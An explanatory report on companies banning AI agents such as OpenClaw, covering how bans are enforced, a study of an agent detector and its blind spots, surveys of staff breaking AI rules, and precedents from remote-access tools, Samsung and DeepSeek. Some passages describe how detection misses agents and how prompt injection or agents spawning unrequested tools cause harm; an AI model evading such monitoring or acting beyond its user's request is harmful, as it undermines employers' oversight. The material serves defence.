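These conditions are reasonable candidates for a shared standard, partly because a company could meet them with any agent. But the agreement on them is weaker evidence than it seems, because most are old computer security rules applied to a new kind of program, and the banks were reacting to the same incident. The overlap shows what security specialists consider sensible, but nobody has compared losses at companies that follow the rules with losses at companies that don't.

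Human approval has wide support in principle, but a standard would have to specify which actions need it, because IBM and Deloitte make a good case against checking everything. Limits on running time are a weaker candidate for a standard for now. They appear in only one source's account of the banks, and OpenClaw's guard against an agent repeating the same action is off by default. A sensible limit would also differ greatly between an agent that sorts email and one that reviews loans.

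A standard would also have to cover changes made after an agent is tested, such as a new model or a connection to the payroll system. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends reassessing the controls whenever an agent gets a new model, tool connection, prompt or broader mandate, with more attention to riskier changes (Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). He also wants auditors to test the whole sequence of an agent's actions, including unexpected paths. An agent could pass separate tests for reading customers' files and sending email, even though the combination allows it to leak those files.

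A company can give its own agent a login, but other organisations, such as banks, cannot verify it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working with other standards bodies on digital credentials that different organisations can verify. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, told Daly that an agent could then point to a verified person who had authorised it to do particular things within set limits. A bank could check whether a $1,200 payment was within the customer's limit before sending the money, which it cannot do when an agent logs in with the customer's password.

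## How bans are enforced and how often staff ignore them

An employer can ban agents quickly, but to enforce the ban it has to find out who is running one. This is harder than it was with chatbots, which employees mostly opened in a browser, where the company's web filter could record the visit. An agent may be an installed program, a code editor extension or a short script the employee wrote.

### What employers can see

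Many employees don't know what their employer's AI policy says, so some who break a ban have probably never heard of it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey report from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that almost one in five employees did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Among those who used AI at work, 56% had used a tool without knowing whether their employer allowed it.

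An allowlist blocks any program that isn't on it, so it works even on staff who haven't read the rules. One software company in WIRED's February 2026 report permits only about 15 programs. A list that short might suit an accounts department, but developers are harder to restrict this way because they need to run code they have just written, which could include an agent.

Approved programs can also gain agents. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* lists Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom among the products that already include them. An employer that wants to keep these products without their agents has to look for a setting that turns the agents off.

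Network blocks stop computers from reaching particular services by comparing traffic with a catalogue of applications. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000. According to Canale and Soulis, these filters have trouble distinguishing an approved program from an unapproved script if both use the same AI company, and blocking that company stops both. The filters also miss laptops away from the office network unless the laptops have extra software.

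Network blocks may miss AI use on personal devices. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a community bank employee used a personal account on a personal device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US securities regulator, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. The block would probably not have stopped this upload, but tighter access might have kept the records off the employee's device.

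A software inventory lists the programs installed on each computer, usually from records that the operating system keeps. It can show that someone has installed a desktop agent, but not whether they use it. A home-made script doesn't appear in the inventory because it has no installer.

Monitoring software on a device can check which programs are running and what they connect to. Microsoft's security software now does this for a list of agents, including Claude Desktop and ChatGPT Desktop. When Canale and Soulis reviewed it in November 2026, it could block only one agent on the list. Microsoft tells administrators that "end users are not notified or affected" by the scans, so employees who don't know about the ban won't learn of it from them.

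| Method | What the employer learns | Main gap | Does it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nothing, unless staff report themselves | Staff who ignore the policy or have not read it | No |
| Allowlist | Which unapproved programs staff tried to open | Agents built into approved software | Yes, if the agent is a separate program |
| Network block | Which AI services a computer contacts | Which program made the contact | Yes, along with approved tools that use the same service |
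| Software inventory | Which products staff have installed | Home-made agents, and whether anyone uses the products | No |
| Monitoring on the device | Which programs are running and what they connect to | Depends on how often it checks and which services it recognises | Sometimes |

### Telling an agent from ordinary software

Security software often catches unknown viruses by their behaviour, but agents are harder to identify this way because ordinary programs can behave like them. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, as do code library installers and administrators' maintenance scripts. Canale and Soulis call a program a "behavioural twin" if it does exactly what an agent does but talks to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that ignores which service a program talks to must either flag both the agent and its twin or miss both.

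Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents. Most of these ran harmless commands in the background while contacting a real AI service with an invalid key, so that no prompt was sent and nobody paid for anything. The test also included three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as a script that queries a model but has no tools, and nine harmless workloads. Three of the workloads were behavioural twins, five were routine developer jobs such as downloading and building code, and one imitated a situation that had caused a false alarm in an earlier version of their detector. They ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times as an administrator.

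Two simple behavioural rules did badly. The first flagged any script-running program that had an encrypted internet connection and a command line open beneath it. The second applied the same test to all programs. Each rule raised four false alarms among nine harmless workloads, flagging all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The first rule found nine of the 12 agents and the second found ten. A detector that matched only product names raised no false alarms but found no agents, because none of the synthetic agents was a product.

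Agent Detector, the researchers' own tool, combines how a program behaves with which service it uses, and also checks configuration files and installed software. With ordinary user rights, it flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in most runs. It also found all three components every time.

That perfect score makes the program look more reliable than it is. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one agent in every administrator run. Canale and Soulis had also corrected their detector after earlier versions failed on five of the test cases, so its success on those five shows little more than that the corrections work. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it can find runs from 74% to 100%. Canale and Soulis say the test shows where each method fails and do not claim to have ranked the detectors.

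The result for the behavioural rules is better supported. It follows from the logic of the twins, and the rules also made mistakes on real software that happened to be running on the workstation. One rule flagged the code editor and part of Windows. An employer that used such a rule to discipline staff would punish developers for using ordinary work tools.

Timing is the detector's main weakness. In the test, it scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting, but in an office it would scan once an hour. Canale and Soulis therefore ran another experiment, in which an agent worked in short bursts and the detector scanned it 40 times at random moments. The detector found the agent in 15 of the 40 scans.

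At that rate, if each scan is independent, an employee who ran such an agent for eight hours would have about a 98% chance of being detected at least once that day. Someone who used it for an hour a day would go undetected on most days but have about a 90% chance of being detected within a working week. Real agents may be visible more or less often than this one. The detector can also miss agents that run only briefly or that it cannot connect with a known AI service. An empty report is therefore weak evidence that a computer has no agents on it.

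Agent Detector notifies the employee each time a scan finds an unapproved agent. Canale and Soulis chose notices over blocking partly because they think blocking too early drives employees to use agents where the company cannot see them. An employer that wants to block agents can pass the findings to its other security tools.

Checking laptops every hour also means monitoring the people who use them. Even if the software records only an agent's name, the hourly results show when each employee used it. Canale and Soulis advise companies under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to assume that they need a formal assessment of the effect on employees' rights. Consent is a poor legal basis for the monitoring because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. In France, a company with at least 50 staff must also consult its works council before introducing such monitoring, so it could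 ban OpenClaw weeks before it can lawfully check whether staff are complying.

### A model of how unapproved software multiplies

Some of the scripts that an agent writes may call a language model and create further scripts, so shadow IT can multiply without an employee installing anything. Canale and Soulis express this in a short equation for the number of unapproved tools in a company:

next month's tools = (1 − δ + σφ) × this month's tools + ρA

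Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of tools each creates in a month. Every month, the company removes or staff abandon a share δ of all the tools. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each of these creates σ new tools a month without anyone asking it to.

If σφ is larger than δ, the tools reproduce faster than the company removes them, and their number grows exponentially. If it is smaller, removal eventually catches up with creation and the number levels off.

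Suppose a company starts with no tools, ten employees each create one a month, and a fifth of the tools disappear every month. A quarter of the tools are agents. If each agent creates 0.4 new tools a month, σφ is 0.1, which is below the removal rate of 0.2. If each agent creates 1.2, σφ is 0.3 and the company is above the threshold.

| Months | Tools, below the threshold | Tools, above the threshold |
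|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | 214 |
| 24 | 92 | 885 |
| 36 | 98 | 2,991 |

The company below the threshold never passes 100 tools. If none of its tools could create others, it would level off at 50.

In this model, a ban works mainly by reducing A, the number of people who use agents. If it halves that number from the start, the company has half as many tools at every date. This improvement lasts if σφ is below the threshold. Above it, the total still doubles roughly every seven months once it is large, so the ban delays the growth by about seven months. Doubling the removal rate to 40% would do more, because σφ would then fall below the threshold and the total would level off at 100. But a company can only deliberately remove tools it has found, which is why the paper emphasizes detection so heavily.

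This argument is theoretical. Canale and Soulis know of no data on σ, the rate at which unapproved tools create more tools by themselves, and they do not say that any real company is above the threshold. Their equation also lets growth continue without limit, whereas a real company would run out of useful tasks or notice the bill from its AI supplier. The safest conclusion is that a company should look for what an agent has left behind as well as for the agent itself.

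### How many employees break the rules

In a widely cited survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 44% of employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, including 13% who said they did so only rarely. Nearly half had put company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool.

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School, the workplace findings are based on a little over 32,000 workers. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2025, almost a year before OpenClaw existed. Nearly three-quarters of the AI users had used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and the list of tools had no category for agents, so the 44% is mostly a figure about chatbots.

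In the same survey, rule-breaking of this kind was most common, at 67%, among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI. The rate was 56% where the employer had a policy to guide the use of generative AI and 33% where there was no policy. According to the study, this suggests that outright bans may be ineffective.

The comparison cannot show whether bans work, because the survey put the question only to people who use AI. Suppose 60 people at a company use chatbots and a ban persuades 40 of them to stop. If 13 of the remaining 20 admit to breaking the rules, the reported rate of rule-breaking is 65%, even though the ban has cut use by two-thirds. Employees at companies without an AI policy also have fewer AI rules to break, and some employers may have imposed a ban because their staff were already careless.

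Some employees in the survey do seem to comply. About 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of these said one reason was that their employer had not approved or allowed it. They make up nearly 4% of all employees, a sizable share given that only 6% of those asked about their employer's policy reported a ban on generative AI.

In July 2025, IBM reported on 600 organisations that had all had a breach (IBM, 2025). One in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval. Only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use, and 34% of those with AI policies regularly checked for unapproved tools. Together, these figures suggest that only about one in eight had a policy and regularly checked for unapproved tools.

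Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, though these organisations may have weaker security in general. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) describes shadow AI as unapproved internet-based tools that workers download or use. This includes chatbots and many other tools, and the figures do not separate out agents.

A year later, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's summary of IBM's 2026 report on 602 breached organisations. More than two-thirds of the organisations still had no process to limit shadow AI. The breaches happened between March 2025 and February 2026, and OpenClaw was popular only in the last few weeks of that period. Coding agents, which were already common among developers, may explain some of the increase, but the published figures do not show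 how much.

Newer surveys of employees often don't separate agents from other AI tools either. One example is Lenovo's survey of 6,000 staff of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of them used AI without oversight from the IT department. Using a tool without IT oversight is also different from using one that the employer has forbidden.

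In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned agents for work tasks. Microsoft explains elsewhere that the figure comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. They might have been describing their own habits or estimating their colleagues', and neither would be a good guide to staff in general. The survey was also too early to capture much use of OpenClaw.

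Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The figure for AI tools in general was 17.6%, up from 6.3% a year earlier. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, paid for the research. Microsoft sells security tools, so both companies gain when employers worry about agents they cannot see.

Direct measurements of what runs on staff computers are better evidence than managers' impressions. Canale and Soulis cite data from Snyk on nearly 10,000 developers' machines. Half of the developers had at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to tools or data, and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Snyk also estimates that security departments see about a third of the AI in use at their companies. But employers may have approved many of these programs, and developers are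 far keener on agents than most office workers are.

The surveys show that many people use AI at work without permission, and this is probably true of agents too. But none of these figures measures the share of employees who ran an agent after their employer banned it, and it is still unclear how many people a ban on agents stops.

### Whether bans are futile

Bello and Hastings conclude from a mathematical model that prohibition leaves risk nearly unchanged. The model has five levels of governance and covers employees' use of personal chatbot accounts for work, not their use of agents.

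One of its main measures is the share of standard AI safeguards that a company cannot enforce on accounts it does not own. This share falls from about 0.77 to 0.08 as the company adopts all seven types of technical control, such as web filters and software that stops confidential files from leaving the company.

The model defines prohibition as a written ban with none of the seven. The equation therefore keeps the gap at 0.77 regardless of any company's experience. If an employer added a web filter to the same ban, the equation would give a gap of about 0.67. Bello and Hastings acknowledge this and describe the model as showing a direction, not a measured effect. It supports the claim that an unenforced ban is weak, but it provides very little evidence about an allowlist of 15 programs.

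They also argue, independently of the equation, that a ban doesn't fix the slow or unsuitable official tools that led employees to look for their own. If the company offers no alternative, some employees will keep using the banned tools and hide it. Fewer people then use the tools, but the company knows less about those who do.

Security Boulevard goes further in its response to Gartner's advice on AI browsers, calling a blanket ban "a futile attempt". It argues that staff under pressure to be productive always find workarounds, and that someone whose AI browser is blocked can paste the same document into a chatbot. It also notes that everyday office software contains agents: "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft." The article ends by recommending security products from six vendors, whose business depends on companies allowing AI and monitoring it.

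Under a ban on agents, staff can still leak data by pasting it into a chatbot. But a chatbot in another tab cannot book a flight or delete a folder, so the ban does remove those risks. Agents inside office software are a gap in the bans, though unlike with OpenClaw, the employer has a contract with the supplier and usually some control over the settings.

A ban can be worth having even if many people break it. Suppose 100 employees would run an agent openly, and a ban leaves 50 of them running it in secret. The total risk falls unless each hidden user is at least twice as dangerous as an open one. That is possible, because hidden users cannot ask IT for help with the settings and may not report accidents. If the employer also uses an allowlist and only five people continue, each would have to be at least 20 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit, which is much less plausible. Nobody has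 measured how many employees keep using banned agents or how much more dangerous hidden use is, but strict enforcement weakens the critics' case.

Defenders of bans can also argue that a temporary ban only has to reduce exposure while the company builds safeguards. For example, an employer that banned OpenClaw in late January 2026 and reconsidered at the end of August avoided the months when the agent's add-on marketplace was least protected, and could then test the more secure version 2.0. It also went seven months without whatever benefit the agent would have provided.

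This defence is weaker if the employer does nothing with the time. Canale and Soulis list approved alternatives as one way to reduce the number of people who use unapproved agents, and the survey evidence on why staff bring their own tools supports this. When Alibaba banned Claude Code, it told its engineers to use Qoder instead. Engineers have less reason to secretly use a banned agent if the approved one is good enough for their work.

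## How earlier bans on unapproved software and remote-access tools ended

Employees began using OpenClaw before their employers had approved it, as they had with many earlier technologies. Since about 2010, companies and governments have banned consumer cloud storage, USB sticks, remote-access tools, chatbots and the Chinese AI service DeepSeek. Several of these bans were later replaced by an official version of the same tool or by permission with conditions. Unlike the earlier technologies, agents choose their own steps, so only some of the lessons from those bans apply to them.

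### What happens once the IT department knows

Cloud services and personal devices made shadow IT much easier to acquire. Canale and Soulis cite a review of 107 studies, which concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much shadow IT there is. An employer that judges its ban by the software it knows about will therefore probably think the ban works better than it does.

In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) examined what happens after a company discovers an unapproved system. In 2015 and 2016 they interviewed people at German and Swiss organisations about 27 such systems, including a customer database and a program for simulating disasters.

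| What the organisation did | Systems |
|---|---|
| Replaced it with another system | 11 |
| Left it with the department that ran it, now openly | 8 |
| Moved it to the IT department | 4 |
| Shut it down without a replacement | 4 |

Only the last row, which covers four systems, resembles a permanent ban. One of the four was an on-board computer that a waste company's subsidiary had bought to route its trucks. Its operating system, Windows CE, soon became outdated, and the software developer went bankrupt. Head office did not consider routing important enough to replace the system right away.

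The organisations mostly kept systems that worked. The ones they dropped usually had technical faults and depended too heavily on a few people, such as a single programmer or an outside consultant. They dropped only two of the eight most widely used systems. One of these was a file-sharing service that was simple enough to replace with an official one.

These numbers don't show how often each outcome occurs in general, because the interviewees chose cases they considered revealing and undiscovered systems could not be in the sample. The departments had built or commissioned many of the systems for their own work, whereas OpenClaw is a ready-made product. An employer can probably replace OpenClaw with another agent about as easily as it can replace one file-sharing service with another. The scripts and automations that employees have built with OpenClaw are more like the systems the departments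 built or commissioned, and if a department relies on them, banning the agent will not remove the need for them.

One company in the study made an unapproved system easier to replace by having the person who built it help design the official version, using what he knew about the task. An employer that disciplines everyone it catches using an agent is unlikely to get that kind of help.

### Phones, cloud storage and USB sticks

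In the early 2010s, employees put company files on personal phones and in consumer cloud storage accounts that their employers did not control. In 2012 IBM let many employees use their own phones for work but barred them from using Dropbox, the file-sharing service, because it worried that confidential files would leak.

IBM later sold other companies a way to manage the same problem. *Ushering in an Era of Bring-Your-Own-Cloud-Apps* announced a product that detected which outside services employees were using and gave employees a secure way to log in to them. IBM's example was a list of sales contacts that an employee had uploaded to a file-sharing app. An employee who left the company might still be able to open the list on their own phone, because the employer could not close an account that belonged to the employee.

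A company account solves this problem because the employer can close it when someone leaves. By 2018 IBM itself was sending staff to cloud storage. The Register's *IBM bans all removable storage, for all staff, everywhere* (2018) describes a notice that a ban on USB sticks and memory cards would be extended within weeks from parts of the company to all staff worldwide. IBM cited the danger of lost or misused devices and directed employees to its preferred file-sharing service. It had come to trust file-sharing services more than USB sticks, provided that it chose the service.

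The number of employees who obeyed is unknown. The replacement did most of what a USB stick does, so complying caused them little inconvenience, except perhaps when they had to carry files somewhere without an internet connection.

The US Department of Defense banned USB drives after a computer worm called agent.btz. It lifted the ban a few years later, according to Gizmodo's *IBM Bans All Employees From Using Any Removable Storage*. Security bans like this can be temporary, though a few years is a long time to wait for a tool that changes as quickly as an AI agent.

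### Remote-access tools

Remote-access programs such as TeamViewer and AnyDesk let a technician in another city fix an accountant's printer problem by viewing the accountant's screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The program connects to its maker's servers and carries out the technician's commands on the accountant's computer, normally with the accountant's rights. IT departments also use larger products, called remote monitoring and management software, to install updates and run scripts on thousands of computers.

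No earlier technology is closer to an AI agent than remote-access tools. Like them, OpenClaw is a legitimate program that runs with the user's rights, keeps a connection open to a remote service and acts on what it receives. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, so it is unlikely to flag either.

Hawaii's state government restricted remote-access tools in September 2015, with two days' notice. In *Use of Desktop Sharing Software on the State Enterprise Network*, Nacapuy (2015), the state's chief information officer, told departments that the state would block TeamViewer and Windows' remote desktop program from connecting to anyone outside its network. Departments could keep using both tools internally. Nacapuy cited a "potential vulnerability" and did not mention any break-in.

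A department that needed an outside connection could apply to the state's security centre. It had to name the computers, justify the use, and say whether it wanted TeamViewer for collaboration or maintenance. If the centre agreed, a department that only wanted to collaborate had to turn off remote maintenance. One that needed maintenance had to turn off "unattended access", which lets someone connect while nobody is at the computer. It also had to set a one-time password for each session and disable it afterwards.

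The state was fairly well placed to enforce this. Its security centre already had a list of network addresses where it suspected the programs were in use, and it planned to show each department its own entries. Nacapuy also told departments to review every other program that allowed remote connections, since blocking two products would not have stopped anyone from using a third.

In March 2017, the British internet provider TalkTalk tried a cruder block, cutting off TeamViewer for everybody on its network. It did so because hundreds of scammers had used the program to take control of its customers' computers, according to The Register's *TalkTalk blocks TeamViewer* (2017). TalkTalk did not tell customers until a day later, and comments on its forum suggested that even its telephone support staff had not known at first (Sophos, 2017).

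TalkTalk lifted the block within days, after many complaints and questions about whether it had broken rules against discriminating between internet services. It blocked TeamViewer again in December, according to ISPreview's *UK ISP TalkTalk Blocks Popular Internet VPN Tool TeamViewer AGAIN* (2017). TalkTalk had a real problem with fraud, but it could not tell from the network whether a session belonged to a scammer or to a daughter fixing her father's computer. Hawaii had avoided most of this trouble by asking the people who needed the program to identify themselves in advance.

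### CISA's guidance of 2023

The fullest official advice came on 25 January 2023 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks. CISA wrote *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software* (2023) with the National Security Agency and a centre that shares threat information among state and local governments, because a scam had reached employees on many federal networks.

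The criminals sent emails that looked like help desk messages. In mid-June 2022, one federal employee called the number in such an email, and the person who answered directed the employee to a website. Visitors to such sites downloaded a small program, which then fetched copies of AnyDesk and ScreenConnect, two ordinary remote-access tools. The criminals had set up these copies to connect to their own server.

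Once connected, the criminals persuaded the victim to log in to their bank. They then altered the account summary on the victim's screen to falsely show a refund that was much too large, and asked the victim to send back the difference. CISA identified the campaign only in October, partly by reviewing old records from the government's intrusion-detection system.

The criminals could have got past a ban on installing software because they used portable versions of the tools, which run without installation or administrator rights. An organisation that checked what people installed but not what they ran would have missed the tools. The criminals also did not have to write their own malware, which antivirus software might have recognised.

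CISA recommended that organisations find out which remote-access tools were already in use, decide which to authorise, and block the rest with an allowlist, rather than ban all of them. The allowlist should stop unauthorised tools from being installed or run as portable copies. CISA also recommended searching logs for portable copies and using security software that can detect programs loaded only in memory.

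In voluntary guidance, CISA advised organisations to let authorised tools work only from inside their network or through an approved way into it, such as a virtual private network. It also advised blocking the network ports that remote-access tools commonly use, filtering phishing emails and training staff to recognise them.

### Abuse of approved tools

Criminals have used these tools much more since then. Huntress, a security company with more than 230,000 customers, attributed a quarter of the incidents it saw in 2025 to abuse of remote-management software, up from 7% in 2024, according to the trade news site Channel Dive. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that such abuse appeared in 45% of the incidents Huntress saw on computers and other devices in the first three months of 2026.

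The trend shows that remote-access tools remained a serious problem long after security departments knew about it. It doesn't show that CISA's advice fails, since there is no count of how many victims had followed it. The 2026 figure also may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because an incident can involve several techniques and Huntress may have counted them differently.

*Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, September 2026) describes phishing campaigns that installed a legitimate remote-access tool from MSP360 and used it to install a second, ScreenConnect. If the victim's IT department removed one, the attackers could still get in through the other. A ban on a single product would not have kept these attackers out, though an allowlist with neither tool on it might have.

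An allowlist gives less protection when an attack comes through an approved product. *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026) reports that attackers abused a ScreenConnect add-on in November 2026 to put malicious software on 288 computers. ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect, responded by disabling five third-party add-ons across about 400 of its partners' systems. A company could have carefully assessed ScreenConnect before approving it and still been exposed through code that ConnectWise had not written.

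OpenClaw's skills create the same problem, so an employer again has to approve each add-on as well as the main program. ConnectWise could at least disable the suspicious add-ons centrally, but an employer may have no comparable control over an agent on an employee's own server.

### Samsung and the chatbot bans of 2023

Samsung's ban on chatbots ended after about three years. In May 2023 the company banned generative AI on its computers, tablets and phones and on its internal networks, according to Taipei Times (2023). It only asked employees not to enter company information or personal data when using the tools on personal devices. NDTV reported that Samsung confirmed the ban for its mobile and appliances division after cases of "misuse". Employees who broke the security policy could face disciplinary action (Fortune, 2023).

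JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup banned or restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, a few months after its release, and Goldman Sachs also restricted similar services. By late 2026 the major US banks were running AI agents in payments and wealth management, so they no longer objected to generative AI as such. They may still have had the 2023 rules in place, because a bank can use a model under its own contract and forbid staff to use the public version.

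In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis cite, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, and about half were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. The survey was not limited to companies with bans, but it suggests that many staff did not wait for their employers to approve a product.

Samsung reopened access in steps. It first encouraged employees to use Gauss, its own AI platform. Later, according to SamMobile, Samsung Electronics and two affiliates allowed ChatGPT under separate security procedures, mainly in departments that had to work with different AI technologies. Product development departments mostly had to wait, which is consistent with Samsung's fear of losing technical secrets.

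Samsung tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees in April and May 2026 and surveyed their preferences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. On 12 June, the company gave the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances access to all three (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*).

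The terms were quite different from the free use that Samsung had banned. Employees had to complete security training before they got access, and the company was writing detailed rules for different jobs (Digital Today). Han (2026) reports in *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* that employees also had to use the business editions of the three services, which include data protection and let the company manage access. Samsung kept Gauss, partly because it connects to the company's internal systems.

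These terms address the original leak fairly directly. An employee who pastes source code into a business account sends it to a supplier under contract with Samsung, through an account Samsung controls. The code still leaves the company, so Samsung has accepted some of the risk it refused in 2023.

Security was probably not Samsung's only consideration. Its executive chairman had called for faster adoption of AI and wider use of outside services, and the company was working with OpenAI to supply memory chips for OpenAI's data centres. Better safeguards made it possible to lift the ban, but these interests gave Samsung reasons to do so in 2026. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

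Samsung's semiconductor division, which has the most sensitive secrets, was the last to move toward allowing outside AI. According to SamMobile, one of the earlier leaks happened there when an employee entered source code into ChatGPT. On 11 June 2026, the division had no date for introducing outside AI. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for all of Samsung Electronics' employees in Korea, which would include chip engineers there. A day after that, Han described the rollout as gradual and reported that observers were still predicting it would reach the chip division, so its engineers may not yet have had access.

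The OpenAI deal also included Codex, a coding agent. Samsung had once forbidden employees to paste text into a chatbot, and it was now giving them software that can take actions. This gives some support to the expectation that today's bans on agents will end the same way. But Samsung's published terms concern training, accounts and data, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement which actions Codex may take at Samsung without an employee's approval.

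### DeepSeek

In early 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became hugely popular within days, and governments and companies restricted it because, under its privacy policy, it stored users' data on servers in China. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service at the end of January. In the first week of February, Australia barred it from government devices, several South Korean ministries cut off access, and Kakao told its employees not to use it for work.

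DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in mid-February, on the privacy regulator's recommendation. It resumed them in late April after revising its privacy policy for Korean users. Ministries and employers did not have to lift their own bans as a result, since an official with confidential files has more to protect than a private user.

DeepSeek had also published the model, so a company could run it on its own servers without sending anything to China. The bans on the app did not address that use. Staff could switch to plenty of other chatbots, which probably made these bans easier to follow than a ban on chatbots in general. The situation is similar when an employer bans one company's agent and offers another, as Alibaba did with Claude Code, but an employer that bans all agents is asking its staff to give up much more.

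### How agents differ from remote-access tools

Remote-access tools are the best of these precedents for agents, but the comparison has limits. The table compares the two in ordinary use, assuming the agent has its user's permissions and does not have to ask before each action.

| Question | Remote-access tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the commands? | A person at the other end, or a script that person wrote | A model, which works out each step from the user's request |
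| How fast do actions follow? | At a person's pace, or much faster with a script | Within seconds, at any hour, until the task ends or somebody stops it |
| Can outside text steer the program? | No, though it can fool the people using the program | Yes, through prompt injection |
| Does the log show who decided? | Usually the account that connected, which leads to a person unless someone stole it | Often only the user's account, whether the idea came from the user, the model or a stranger's email |
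| Does approving the product settle the risk? | No: the company must also control who connects and which add-ons they use | No: the company must also control what the agent reads and what it can do |

Remote-management software and AI agents differ less in speed than in whether someone can review their actions beforehand. An administrator can use remote-management software to run a script on every computer in a company at once, and CISA warns that an attacker who breaks into a firm that manages other companies' computers can reach many of its customers. But a colleague can read the script before it runs, while nobody can read an agent's steps in advance because the model chooses each one after seeing the result of the last.

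The scam that CISA described began with text from outside, an email, but it also needed a person to call a number or visit a website and then log in to a bank. Each step gave the employee a chance to become suspicious, and CISA advised training staff to make that more likely. If an agent reads the email first, the employee loses those chances.

The least obvious difference is in the log. Suppose a technician deletes a folder during a remote session. The manager can see from the log whose session it was and ask the technician why. If an agent deletes the folder, the manager can ask the employee, who may truthfully answer that they only told it to tidy up. The reason might be a misunderstanding, or a sentence in a file the agent had opened. To find out, the company would need a record of what the agent had read before it acted.

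Much of CISA's advice works for agents with few changes. An organisation can find out which agents its staff use, authorise some and block the rest. CISA's warning about portable programs applies especially well, because a home-made agent also runs without an installer or administrator rights. Blocking ports is less useful, since an agent can reach its model through the same kind of encrypted connection that a web browser uses. Restricting connections to the company's own network does little about an agent already running on an employee's laptop inside that network.

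A more basic problem is that Hawaii's rules for remote maintenance would be impractical for many AI agents. The state made remote maintenance safer by requiring someone to be present and giving each session its own password. Both conditions suit a technician who repairs a printer once a month. An agent that checked a mailbox every half hour would need 48 passwords a day and someone to watch it each time, but people use such agents largely so that they don't have to be present.

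Employers can still tie permission to a purpose, as the rules did. Hawaii's departments had to turn off maintenance features if they only needed collaboration. A company can likewise limit an agent that only summarises email to read-only access, whatever steps the agent chooses.

Samsung's solution applies less fully to agents. A contract with the supplier, a company account and employee training address most of the risks of pasting text into a chatbot. They also help with agents, which send data to their suppliers too. But an agent can forward a customer list to a stranger even if its supplier honours the contract. An employer that lifts its ban on agents on the same terms as its chatbot ban will have addressed leaks to the supplier, but will still have to decide what the agent may do.

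## How private restrictions become norms or law

Samsung's chatbot ban applied to Samsung's own staff and devices. A private restriction has wider effects if people outside the company copy it, put it into contracts, challenge it or turn it into a public rule. It can also make a public rule seem unnecessary.

| Route | Steps | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One company bans agents; competitors and advisers hear about it; they adopt or recommend the same ban until refusing agents is normal | Companies that allow agents start to do better |
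| Contracts | An insurer, auditor or large customer decides that agents are a risk and adds a condition to its contracts; the other party complies or goes elsewhere | Somebody else offers easier terms |
| Dispute | A company shuts outsiders out; they complain or sue; a regulator or court decides who is right | The two sides settle privately |
| Official adoption | Many companies follow the same practice; officials recommend it; regulators or courts come to expect it of everyone | Officials prefer a rule of their own |
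| Forestalling | Companies restrain themselves; there is less harm to complain about; nobody campaigns for a law | A serious accident happens anyway |

Dates alone are not enough to show that a restriction followed one of these routes. An official's statement that the restriction was a reason for acting is much better evidence, as is an order reversing the restriction.

### Copying

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, argues that organisations in the same field grow alike for three reasons. Managers who are unsure what works imitate organisations that seem successful. Professionals who share training and consultants carry ideas from one employer to the next. Companies also face pressure from governments and other organisations they depend on. A practice can spread through any of these pressures whether or not it works well.

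A head of security deciding whether to allow OpenClaw in February 2026 had good reason to be unsure, since nobody had reliable figures on losses caused by agents. Joining other companies in banning it was safer for the manager's career than being the only one to allow it. Gartner's advice on AI browsers could also spread a ban, by giving many security departments the same recommendation at once.

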